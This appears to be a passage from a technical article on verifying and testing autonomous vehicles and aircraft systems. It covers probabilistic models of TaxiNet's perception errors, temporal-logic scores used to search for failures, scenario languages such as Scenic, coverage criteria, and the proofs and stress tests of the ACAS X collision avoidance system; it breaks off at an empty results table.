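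A proof based on an error limit has to allow for the worst permitted error at every step, even if such errors are rare. Probabilistic models instead use how often each error occurs. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the full-size version of Boeing's taxiing network TaxiNet with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes one class for another. They sorted the aircraft's heading into three classes, with "straight" covering deviations of up to about 12 degrees, and counted the network's answers on 11,108 images.

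| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The tables, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. If the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, it has a 61% chance of continuing straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. Each figure is calculated by adding the probabilities of all the pairs of position and heading estimates that lead to that command. The 61% includes cases where the network gets both position and heading wrong but the errors cancel out.

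A program called a probabilistic model checker repeats this calculation step by step to find the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Calculating 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The network's size doesn't matter, because the model contains only the network's outputs.

The percentages are estimates, however. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final result, but within two hours they could do so for at most four steps. The zero in the table is uncertain too. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model sets the probability of this error to zero, but by the 3/n rule it could still happen about once in 700 images.

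The model also simplifies by assuming that errors in successive steps are independent once the state is known. According to the table, the network mistakes a right heading for straight 37.7% of the time, so the model gives five such errors in a row a probability of 0.8%. If a shadow on the taxiway causes the error, all five frames may well show the same shadow, and the true probability could be far higher. Mitra and colleagues list models of such links over time as future work.

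The images also have to represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones, a difference that an overall average would hide. The researchers then calculated the chance of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each, assuming the least favourable start that gives the aircraft at least a 90% probability of being on the centreline and heading straight.

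| Light on the two stretches | Chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model makes the system look unsafe in all conditions, but it is ten times too pessimistic for bright days and far too optimistic for dark ones.

Watson and colleagues also have a rule for combining stretches when nobody knows the order in advance. They look for a condition on the starting state that still holds at the end of every stretch. If each stretch that starts this way has an error probability of at most ε, then k stretches in any order have one of at most

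1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright stretches they could prove this with ε = 0.01, which bounds the probability of error at 9.6% over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five. They advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so coarse. The comparison between conditions is more useful, since engineers can use it to find where the network needs work. They leave gradual changes, such as dusk, for future work.

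### Checking the model in a new place

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Jordan Peper and colleagues (August 2025), gives a confidence interval for each probability in such a table and checks the intervals against data from any new environment. If a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, for example, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 89% to 98%. The resulting interval Markov model gives a minimum probability that the system is safe, and this minimum holds with a chosen level of confidence in the data.

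The team tested this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The model guaranteed a success probability of at least 58%, although the vehicle succeeded in every simulation under the original conditions. For four new data sets from those conditions, the estimated probability that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. For ten data sets with a large systematic error in the position estimates, that probability was zero, and the vehicle's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%.

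The method clearly identified these ten environments as different, but they were easy cases. The team left out smaller shifts because it could not say conclusively whether they fell outside the model. The reported probabilities are also medians over the states in the model, so the ranges may fit much worse in up to half of those states. The theorem for new environments covers only the strictest version, which uses the state with the worst fit.

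On Mountain Car, Peper and colleagues proved a success probability of 99.91%, but for a car that starts at top speed and only about four steps from the goal. The guaranteed probability also depends on the grid. In a small comparison on the waypoint task, halving the cell width raised it from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same vehicle.

### What the proof now claims

Suppose engineers record 99 stops, take the largest error from each, and find that the 95th smallest of these errors is 2 metres. If the next stop comes from the same mix of conditions, the braking proof with e = 2 then shows that the car will avoid the obstacle with at least 95% probability. This guarantee no longer covers every input, and some camera image might still produce an error of 10 metres. But the true chance of avoiding the obstacle may be well above 95%, because an error of more than 2 metres causes a crash only if it delays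 the braking too long.

A guarantee of 95% per stop is far too weak for a car. Conformal prediction needs 999,999 recorded stops to lower the permitted failure probability to one in a million. So combining a proof with data doesn't avoid the large number of trials that makes testing alone so expensive.

Testers can measure perception errors on ordinary drives without waiting for crashes, and they learn from each drive how large the errors were, not just whether the car passed. They can also reuse the recordings in a proof for a car with better brakes, provided the new brakes don't change the distribution of errors.

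Engineers can also add a margin by setting e to 4 instead of 2. The car then brakes two metres earlier, which is a minor drawback. To know how much safer this makes the car, they need to know how often the network is wrong by more than 4 metres, but ordinary drives may contain very few such errors.

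## How do formal specifications improve testing?

Large perception errors are rare on ordinary drives, but testers can use a simulator to search for conditions that cause them, such as low sun or a badly parked van. To guide the search, they need a number that shows how close each run came to failure, which a formal specification can provide. Recording only whether there was a collision would not distinguish a near miss from an empty road.

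### Turning a requirement into a score

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines inequalities, such as "the car is at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian", with words such as "always", "eventually", "and" and "not". Each formula is either true or false for a given run, and it also has a score. At each moment, the score of an inequality is its margin, so a distance of 4 metres scores 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. "Always" takes the smallest score over the period and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. If the score is negative, the run violated the requirement.

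Here are two short runs in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: distance in metres | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Run A: margin | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Run B: distance in metres | 14 | 9 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Run B: margin | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Run A scores 0.6 on the requirement "always at least 2.5 metres", and run B scores −0.3. The car hits nobody in either run, but only run A meets the requirement.

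The same rules work for more complicated requirements. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested Boeing's TaxiNet in runs of 30 seconds. Within the first 10 seconds, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and then it had to stay there. If p is its sideways offset, the score is

max over t from 0 to 10 of [ min over s from t to 30 of (1.5 − |p(s)|) ]

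Suppose the aircraft starts 6 metres off, is still 3 metres off after five seconds, reaches 1.2 metres at ten seconds and stays within that distance afterwards. The smallest margin from ten seconds onward is 0.3. Counting from any earlier moment gives a smaller margin, so the score is 0.3.

Researchers call this score "robustness", but it is unrelated to the local robustness of a network. If one formula combines a margin in metres with a margin in engine revolutions per minute, the margin in metres will nearly always be the smaller number, so the engine margin will hardly affect the score. Conditional requirements can also pass without being tested. "If the light is red, the car stops" means "the light is not red, or the car stops", so any run without a red light passes.

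The score also handles deadlines poorly. Suppose a car has to stop within five seconds and is still rolling at 1 metre per second at the deadline. It gets the same score whether it stops a moment later or keeps rolling for a minute. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) extends the logic so that the score also reflects such differences in time.

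### Searching for a failure

Falsification means searching on purpose for an input or scenario that violates the specification. With a score, this becomes an optimisation problem:

minimise score(M(u)) over all permitted inputs u

where M(u) is the simulated run that results from the input u. The search stops as soon as a score falls below zero. Because the scores contain minimums and maximums and the simulator is usually a black box, most tools use methods that don't need gradients.

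*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout violates the limit, with a top speed of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2.

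Violations are so rare among the possible inputs that random sampling found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. FReaK, the best tool on this problem in a 2025 competition, needed 4.8 simulations on average to find one. It fits a simpler model to the simulations so far and searches that model for the next input to try.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to choose the inputs instead. Given the requirement, the names of the inputs and the scores of earlier runs, the model proposed ten numbers. It found a violation on its first try every time, presumably because its training data already linked more throttle and no brake to higher speed. A smaller language model needed 1.4 simulations on average with the names and the requirement, but 25.2 with only numbered inputs and scores, and in that setting it failed in one attempt out of ten.

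The language model, limited to only 100 simulations per attempt, matched or beat the best competition tool on 14 of 21 specifications. It never found a violation on four others. Two of these concern the car's gear, which is a whole number, so the score stays the same over wide ranges of inputs and can't guide the search toward a violation. None of the 21 specifications involves a camera.

A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. On a model of a steam condenser, neither random sampling nor the language model found a violation in ten attempts, but FReaK found one every time. The share of tests that fail during a search also isn't the system's failure rate, because the search deliberately concentrates on bad cases. Only a weighted estimate, like those used for rare events, can correct for that.

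### Describing scenes with a program

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that searches over meaningful features of a scene, such as the position and colour of each car, and uses a simulator to render the images. Searching over individual pixels would mostly produce images that no camera could take.

Engineers can describe these features in Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over how the people and vehicles in them behave. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) includes part of a program in which a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. Each run draws new values for when the pedestrian starts (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). Engineers can add constraints,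 such as keeping cars in their lanes, because placing cars at random would mostly produce impossible traffic.

Other languages leave more of the work to the computer. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of scenario. Roughly, a functional scenario is a description in words, an abstract scenario is a set of formal constraints, a logical scenario is a set of value ranges, and a concrete scenario is a single run with every value fixed. In RoadLogic, the engineer states constraints such as "one car overtakes another", and a logic solver and a motion planner find concrete runs that satisfy them.

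VerifAI repeatedly picks values for the features, runs the simulator, computes the temporal-logic score, and stores the values and score in a table. Some of its search methods use earlier scores to choose the next test, while others ignore them and spread the tests evenly or at random.

In one experiment, a simulated car had to change lanes to get around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found that the perception network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the lane change started too late and the car under test crashed. This failure is more useful to an engineer than one caused by altering a few pixels, because an orange car could appear on a real road.

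In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft met the ten-second requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1% of them.

They plotted the score against each feature to find out why. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, and the aircraft veered off the runway around 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a crossing runway obscures the markings. Surprisingly, TaxiNet also did badly on clear afternoons, when the picture was bright and sharp. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow was in view at those times. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the problem disappeared. To check the controller, they reran the failures with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. Every run then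 met the requirement, so perception errors had caused all the failures.

The team then trained new networks on images drawn from Scenic programs, using as many images as before.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

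Adding failures to the training set doesn't always help. When the team trained the second of these networks further on more images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. They say even 86% is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

### From the simulator to the test track

All of these failures happened in simulators. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined whether such results hold for a real car, using the scenario with the hesitating pedestrian. The car was required to always stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

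They simulated 1,294 cases, and about 2% violated the requirement. The scores showed which combinations of delay, walking distance and hesitation were clearly safe, clearly unsafe or borderline. They chose seven cases from different regions and repeated them on a test track with a real autonomous car and a robotic pedestrian dummy, making 23 runs in total.

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
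|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The table gives the counts behind the 93.3% and 62.5% agreement that Habeeb and colleagues cite. The car hit the dummy in one track run. The simulator clearly helped the team choose track tests. Violations made up about 2% of the simulated cases but 6 of the 23 track runs, so the team needed far less track time to see them than if it had picked cases at random.

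The percentages are very uncertain. The exact 95% interval runs from 24% to 91% for the unsafe verdicts and from 68% to nearly 100% for the safe ones. Even these intervals are too narrow, because repeated runs of the same case aren't independent.

The single failure among the safe verdicts may matter more than the three false alarms. The simulator passed about 1,268 cases. If one in 15 of these were unsafe in reality, it would have missed about 85 dangerous cases, compared with about 16 real failures among the 26 or so cases it flagged. The true number is probably lower than 85, since the team included borderline cases on purpose. But when failures are rare, even a small error rate among the passed cases can mean that the simulator misses more failures than it catches.

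The simulated and real cars can also get similar verdicts while moving differently. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia write that the paths differed significantly, and they want methods that bound the effect of such differences.

### What has the testing covered?

A tester who has stopped finding failures must decide whether to stop. For ordinary software, coverage criteria help with this decision. A common one is the percentage of a program's branches that the tests have run. A low percentage shows that parts of the code are untested.

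In 2017, researchers proposed an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates beyond a threshold. Many variants followed. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes criteria that count the most active neurons in each layer, combinations of neurons, or paths through several layers.

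Some of these measures lack basic properties. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that coverage should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. They criticise a well-known 2023 criterion based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the tests now cover more values.

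A more serious problem is that neuron coverage is only weakly related to the number of faults that tests find, as Zheng and colleagues note in their June 2026 agenda. For example, a set of varied daytime photos may activate most of a network's neurons without including any pedestrians at night.

Researchers therefore measure which situations the tests contain. PhysCov, which Carl Hildebrandt and colleagues presented in 2023, combines what the vehicle's sensors detect with the area the vehicle could physically reach, so a wall far behind the car doesn't count as a new situation. Other criteria use features of the scenario. For example, a University of York project on drones in mines builds a grid of situations from obstacles, lighting and passage width.

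Such grids quickly become too large to test in full. Ten features with five values each have about 9.8 million combinations. Testers can instead require every pair of values from different features to occur together in at least one test, which takes only a few dozen tests. This would probably have exposed TaxiNet's trouble with shadows, which depended mainly on the time of day and the clouds. It could easily have missed Waymo's collision with the utility pole, which required four conditions to coincide.

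Zheng and colleagues also argue, in their October 2026 agenda, that testers should define coverage in terms of the system's hazards. Testers would check whether the tests include known kinds of failure and come close to the limits assumed in proofs. In the braking example with an error limit of 2 metres, they would look for scenes in which the error is nearly 2 metres rather than add more scenes in which it is 10 centimetres.

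If the model is simple enough, a solver can check every configuration at once. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) does this for a drone on a bounded mission. Its model describes the drone's movement in steps, its battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. The paper leaves the positions of the obstacles and zones open and uses a single SMT solver query to check whether any flight in any permitted environment violates the mission requirements. The solver either returns such an environment and flight or shows that none exists within the stated limits.

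But the model contains no camera or perception network, so the proof would not cover failures such as a drone not detecting a cable.

### Ten billion simulated miles

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, thinks the lack of a coverage criterion undermines the case for robotaxi safety. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), he dismissed US claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. He argues that simulated miles are meaningful only if developers relate them to real miles and state the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration. His more fundamental objection is that testers need to show they have covered every dangerous type of situation, and nobody has a theory of how to do that for self-driving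 cars.

The total number of simulated miles doesn't show which situations were tested. Ten billion miles on an empty motorway would provide almost no evidence about how a system handles pedestrians.

A developer whose service has already driven hundreds of millions of miles can make a good case for safety without relying on simulation. Waymo's crash record comes from real streets, where situations arise at their natural frequency, so the statistics don't depend on a list of dangerous situations. That argument is much weaker for a new software release or a new city, where developers rely most on simulation.

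The developer could also point out that coverage doesn't prove ordinary software safe. A test that runs the line "y = 1/(x − 3)" with x = 5 covers it completely, but the program still fails at x = 3. Sifakis's demand that tests cover all dangerous situations is stricter than the standard most software meets. However, nobody can list everything that might happen on a road the way a programmer can list a program's branches.

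Sifakis suggests dividing the task by manoeuvre. He counts about 15 kinds that a self-driving car performs, and engineers can check each one before moving on to combinations, which are harder. There are 225 sequences of two manoeuvres and 3,375 of three, which is manageable, though each can take place in any traffic and weather. Sifakis has a stake in this as chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet to 100,000 cars by 2030. CaoCao is starting with how its cars stop to pick up and drop off passengers.

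### When the camera images are artificial

Tests in a simulator can reveal only faults that depend on things the simulator draws. Tests in X-Plane revealed TaxiNet's trouble with shadows only because X-Plane draws shadows. But X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the tests could not show how TaxiNet performs in drizzle.

One way to measure the gap between simulated and real images is to compare a collection of each statistically. The widely used Fréchet inception distance runs both collections through a standard image network and compares the averages and spreads of the resulting features. But a low distance doesn't guarantee that a perception network will behave the same way on both.

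Rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator and running the perception network on both versions is more informative than comparing overall error rates. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 real pictures and in 20 of the 1,000 simulated copies. The error rates are identical, but if the network misses the pedestrian in both versions of only two scenes, the simulator is a poor guide to which scenes are dangerous, and a search in it will mostly find failures that don't happen on the road.

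Closed-loop comparisons, like the one on the test track, also include the effect of the errors on the car's motion. But a difference in the motion may come from the images, the brakes or the dummy, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell which.

Traditional simulators draw hand-built 3D models, while newer ones produce images with neural networks. UniSim, which the self-driving company Waabi presented in 2023, reconstructs a recorded drive so that testers can move the car to a different path or add and remove other vehicles. GAIA-1, which its competitor Wayve presented the same year, generates driving video from text, earlier video and the car's planned actions. Because these systems learn from real recordings, their light and textures can look much more natural, and nobody has to model every street by hand.

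Testers still need to compare simulation with reality, even when the simulated images are more realistic. A reconstruction tends to get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, and a search for failures often moves it away. Video generators, like the generator networks used in proofs, may draw an object in slightly the wrong place or never draw a rare one.

### Scenarios written by language models

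Writing scenarios and formulas by hand takes time, so researchers have begun using language models. In their June agenda, Zheng and colleagues warn that these models produce fabricated and contradictory output, and that small changes in the prompt change the results. A generated scenario may contain objects in impossible positions or leave out the interaction it was supposed to test, so a person often has to check it.

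The October agenda recommends that the language model write in a small formal language instead of producing simulator code directly. Ordinary programs can then check whether the result is well formed and physically possible, and return any errors to the model to fix. The tool TARGET applies this approach to traffic rules. The model translates a rule into the formal language, and conventional software checks the translation, finds a suitable stretch of road on the map and fills in the numbers. Another tool, SAFE, uses crash reports, including their sketches, to recreate or vary crashes.

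Traffic rules and crash reports complement each other as sources of tests. The rules direct pedestrians to use crosswalks, so tests based only on the rules might never include someone crossing elsewhere, as the woman killed in Tempe did. Crash reports include such cases, but only after someone has been hit.

Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either tool, so it is hard to judge how much human checking they save. The automatic checks also miss some errors, because a well-formed formula can still misstate the rule. Suppose a law requires drivers to give way to people waiting at a crosswalk, but the model's formula mentions only people already on it. A car that drives past a waiting pedestrian then passes the test. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by using the formula to score a few recorded runs whose correct verdicts they already know.

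A language model's errors matter much less when it only proposes inputs, as in the work of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, than when it writes the formula, because a bad formula can make every later test misleading. In their work, the simulator runs each proposed input and a separate program computes the score, so a bad proposal wastes one simulation.

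## What happens when the same system is both proved and tested?

ACAS X, a system that advises airline pilots when another aircraft comes too close, has gone through a machine-checked proof, more than a million simulated encounters, an automated search for failures and months of flight tests. It does not use a neural network, so it shows how proofs and tests compare without the added difficulty of neural perception. In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues made a similar comparison for small neural networks that steer a simulated car using camera images.

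The ACAS Xu networks, a standard problem for verifiers, come from work on a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The version for airliners looks up its advice in a table. To fill the table, the designers modelled each encounter as a series of chance events, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for every alert. A computer then calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation. In flight, the system interpolates between the stored scores and picks the advisory with the highest score, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

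### When is an advisory safe?

A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No advisory can prevent one if the aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre, so nobody could prove that ACAS X always works. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore identifies the situations in which a given advisory is safe.

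They assumed that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed when seen from above, and that the other aircraft, the intruder, also keeps its climb rate. The pilot who gets the advisory complies after a limited delay, with a vertical acceleration of at least a. Suppose this pilot is climbing at a rate v, is told to climb at a rate w or faster, and reacts at once. The slowest permitted response then gains a height of

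h(t) = vt + at²/2 until the climb rate reaches w

h(t) = wt − (w − v)²/(2a) after that

A pilot who complies is always at or above this path, so the advisory is safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path.

For example, two aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second, and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. If the aircraft start 10,000 feet apart, they are within 500 feet horizontally after 9.5 seconds. By then the pilot has gained at least 199 feet, so the advisory is safe. If they start 6,000 feet apart, the guaranteed gain is only 99 feet, one foot less than the 100 feet required. Even from 10,000 feet apart, a pilot who flies level for five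 seconds before reacting gains only 74 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that if an encounter starts in a safe situation and ACAS X changes its advisory only to one that is safe at that moment, no near collision occurs. The theorem covers every position and speed in the model, any number of changes of advisory, and every way of flying that complies with the advisory. It doesn't depend on the contents of the table, so it still holds when the designers change them. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses it as an example of carrying a proof from one version of a model to another.

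### From the theorem to the table

The theorem shows which advisories would be safe, but not which ones ACAS X gives. To find out, the team checked whether the best-scoring advisory met the safety condition in each of the 648,591,384,375 situations stored in the table. They counted a situation as a counterexample only if that advisory failed and another would have passed.

With a reaction time of three seconds, 15.2 billion situations, or 2.3% of the table, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory met the condition, so not all of it was safe. The extended study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), lists these situations separately and limits the check to the roughly 196 billion situations with no earlier advisory in force. Between 7% and 8% of those were counterexamples, and another 5% to 7%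 had no advisory that met the condition.

In one counterexample, the advisory creates the danger. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. One is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other, 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, they pass each other after 22 seconds, about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The climbing pilot levels off after gaining 155 feet, the other aircraft descends to almost the same height, and they pass 67 feet apart.

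Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving. The developers were already simulating large numbers of encounters, and had independently found a very similar "do not climb" error that way.

Many of the other counterexamples were harmless. When engineers ran some of them on the full system, ACAS X often gave a weak advisory first, then corrected it in time. It is designed to do this to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, but the proof had assumed that the pilot follows an unsafe first advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, in which an advisory counts as safe if a later one can still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

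The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent it can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder will catch up whatever the next advisory is. An immediate advisory to climb would avoid the conflict.

The theorem is proved, but the statement about ACAS X is not. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a proof, because they checked only the stored situations and not the interpolated ones between them. Suppose "climb" scores 10 in one stored situation and 0 in the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 in both. Halfway between them, climb and descend each score 5 and level off still scores 6, so ACAS X would choose to level off, which it would not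 do in either stored situation. The check also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

### Searching for the most likely failure

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the official program of a prototype that used the same version of the table. They did not analyse its inner workings because methods that do so usually need a simplified model, as the real system has too many internal variables, whereas a simulation can run the actual program.

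Earlier simulations had shown that ACAS X performed very well on average. In 1.5 million encounters between aircraft that both had the system, the risk of a near collision was 0.28% of the risk without any such system, compared with 0.8% for TCAS, the system ACAS X was designed to replace. But near collisions were too rare for ordinary simulation to produce enough of them to be useful.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. If sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, the search tries to

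maximise P(s₁|s₀) · P(s₂|s₁) · … · P(s_T|s_T₋₁), where the run contains a near collision

A sudden dive by a pilot is improbable under the simulator's model of normal flying, so the search favours failures that require less unusual behaviour. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities because this is more convenient than multiplying the probabilities themselves.

The search program has no access to the internal state of ACAS X. It controls the simulation only by choosing the seed of the random number generator at each step, which determines how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory. To return to an earlier point, it restarts the simulation and replays the same seeds. It builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its time on the promising branches. As in other kinds of falsification, a score guides the search, here based on how far apart the aircraft were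 when they passed each other.

Given the same computing time, this search found far more near collisions than random simulation did. It found them in 18% of the starting situations with two aircraft and 25% of those with three. As with any search for failures, these percentages don't measure how often the system would fail in normal use.

Most of the two-aircraft failures involved several unlucky events. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot started climbing from below the intruder. In another, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate, which left less time to react. Other failures required a pilot to move sharply against the advisory before obeying it, or to accelerate suddenly towards the other aircraft. The proof could not have revealed a failure that depended on a turn or a sudden manoeuvre by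 the intruder, because its model rules both out.

The search also found a deadlock between three aircraft. When two aircraft are in conflict, one sends the other a message such as "do not climb" so that they move in opposite directions. Three aircraft exchange these messages in pairs, so each may receive contradictory ones. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages normally stays level while the others go around it. But if all three receive them, all three get the same target climb rate and converge without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it. Jeannin and colleagues' model has only one intruder, which has no collision avoidance system, so a deadlock cannot occur in it.

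The stress test had limits too. Lee and colleagues simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always obey after a fixed delay. They also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, which probably made sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. They describe no type of failure like the "do not climb" error, in which an advisory makes a safe crossing unsafe during steady flight. The full system may well correct that error before it does harm, but a search of a limited number of starting situations could also have missed it.

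NASA's later paper *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies the method to the version of ACAS X for small drones.

Flight tests revealed problems of another kind. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two large tests, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by Sydney Katz, who also led the TaxiNet proof. That is too few to estimate a tiny failure rate, and the crews had to keep a safe distance throughout. But the flights supplied data to correct the simulations and showed how pilots responded to the alerts. A later nine-month trial across the United States led to changes in the traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft. A check of the table that assumed exact positions could not have revealed the need for either change.

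### A proof for weather between clear and foggy

Ghalan and colleagues used a highway and an arterial (a main city road) in the simulator CARLA. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. The networks only steer, while a separate controller keeps the car at 20 miles per hour. To make the networks easier to verify, the team trained them to copy a larger network of DAVE-2's type, which has about 107,000 ReLUs. The highway copies are much smaller, but the largest arterial copy still has 101,888 ReLUs.

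To define a set of images, the team took two pictures from exactly the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, for example. They then blended the two pixel by pixel:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

If a pixel has a value of 0.2 in the clear picture and 0.6 in the foggy one, it is 0.4 at s = 0.5. As with the formula for brightness and contrast, the verifier has few unknowns to handle, here only s. The method requires pairs of pictures that differ only in the weather, which a simulator can produce but a real drive can't.

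The car must stay in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so its centre can be up to 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, from the centre of the lane. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δ for T seconds, the car moves sideways by about

y = v²T²Δ / (2L)

where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives the largest tolerable error. With T = 1.85 seconds, it is about 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 as a fraction of the maximum steering angle. T stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. The team couldn't derive it, so they chose the value that fitted the drives on the highway and reused it for the arterial.

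At each of 133 camera positions along the arterial, CROWN, the bound-propagation method, bounded how far fog of any strength could move the steering from its value in clear conditions. The network passes if the average change over the lap stays within 0.0120 for every combination of fog strengths, including those in which the strength changes from one position to the next.

Ghalan and colleagues correctly point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions would give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. The worst combination can still be found by running the network on 1,330 separate images, because each position contributes its own term to the average and its worst strength can be found separately. CROWN's main benefit is that it also covers all the strengths between those ten, which takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

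The team also drove each network for three laps in each condition, with the condition always at full strength. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre and whether the bound stayed within the tolerance. Clear conditions have no meaningful proof because the method measures every change relative to them.

| Network | ReLUs | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
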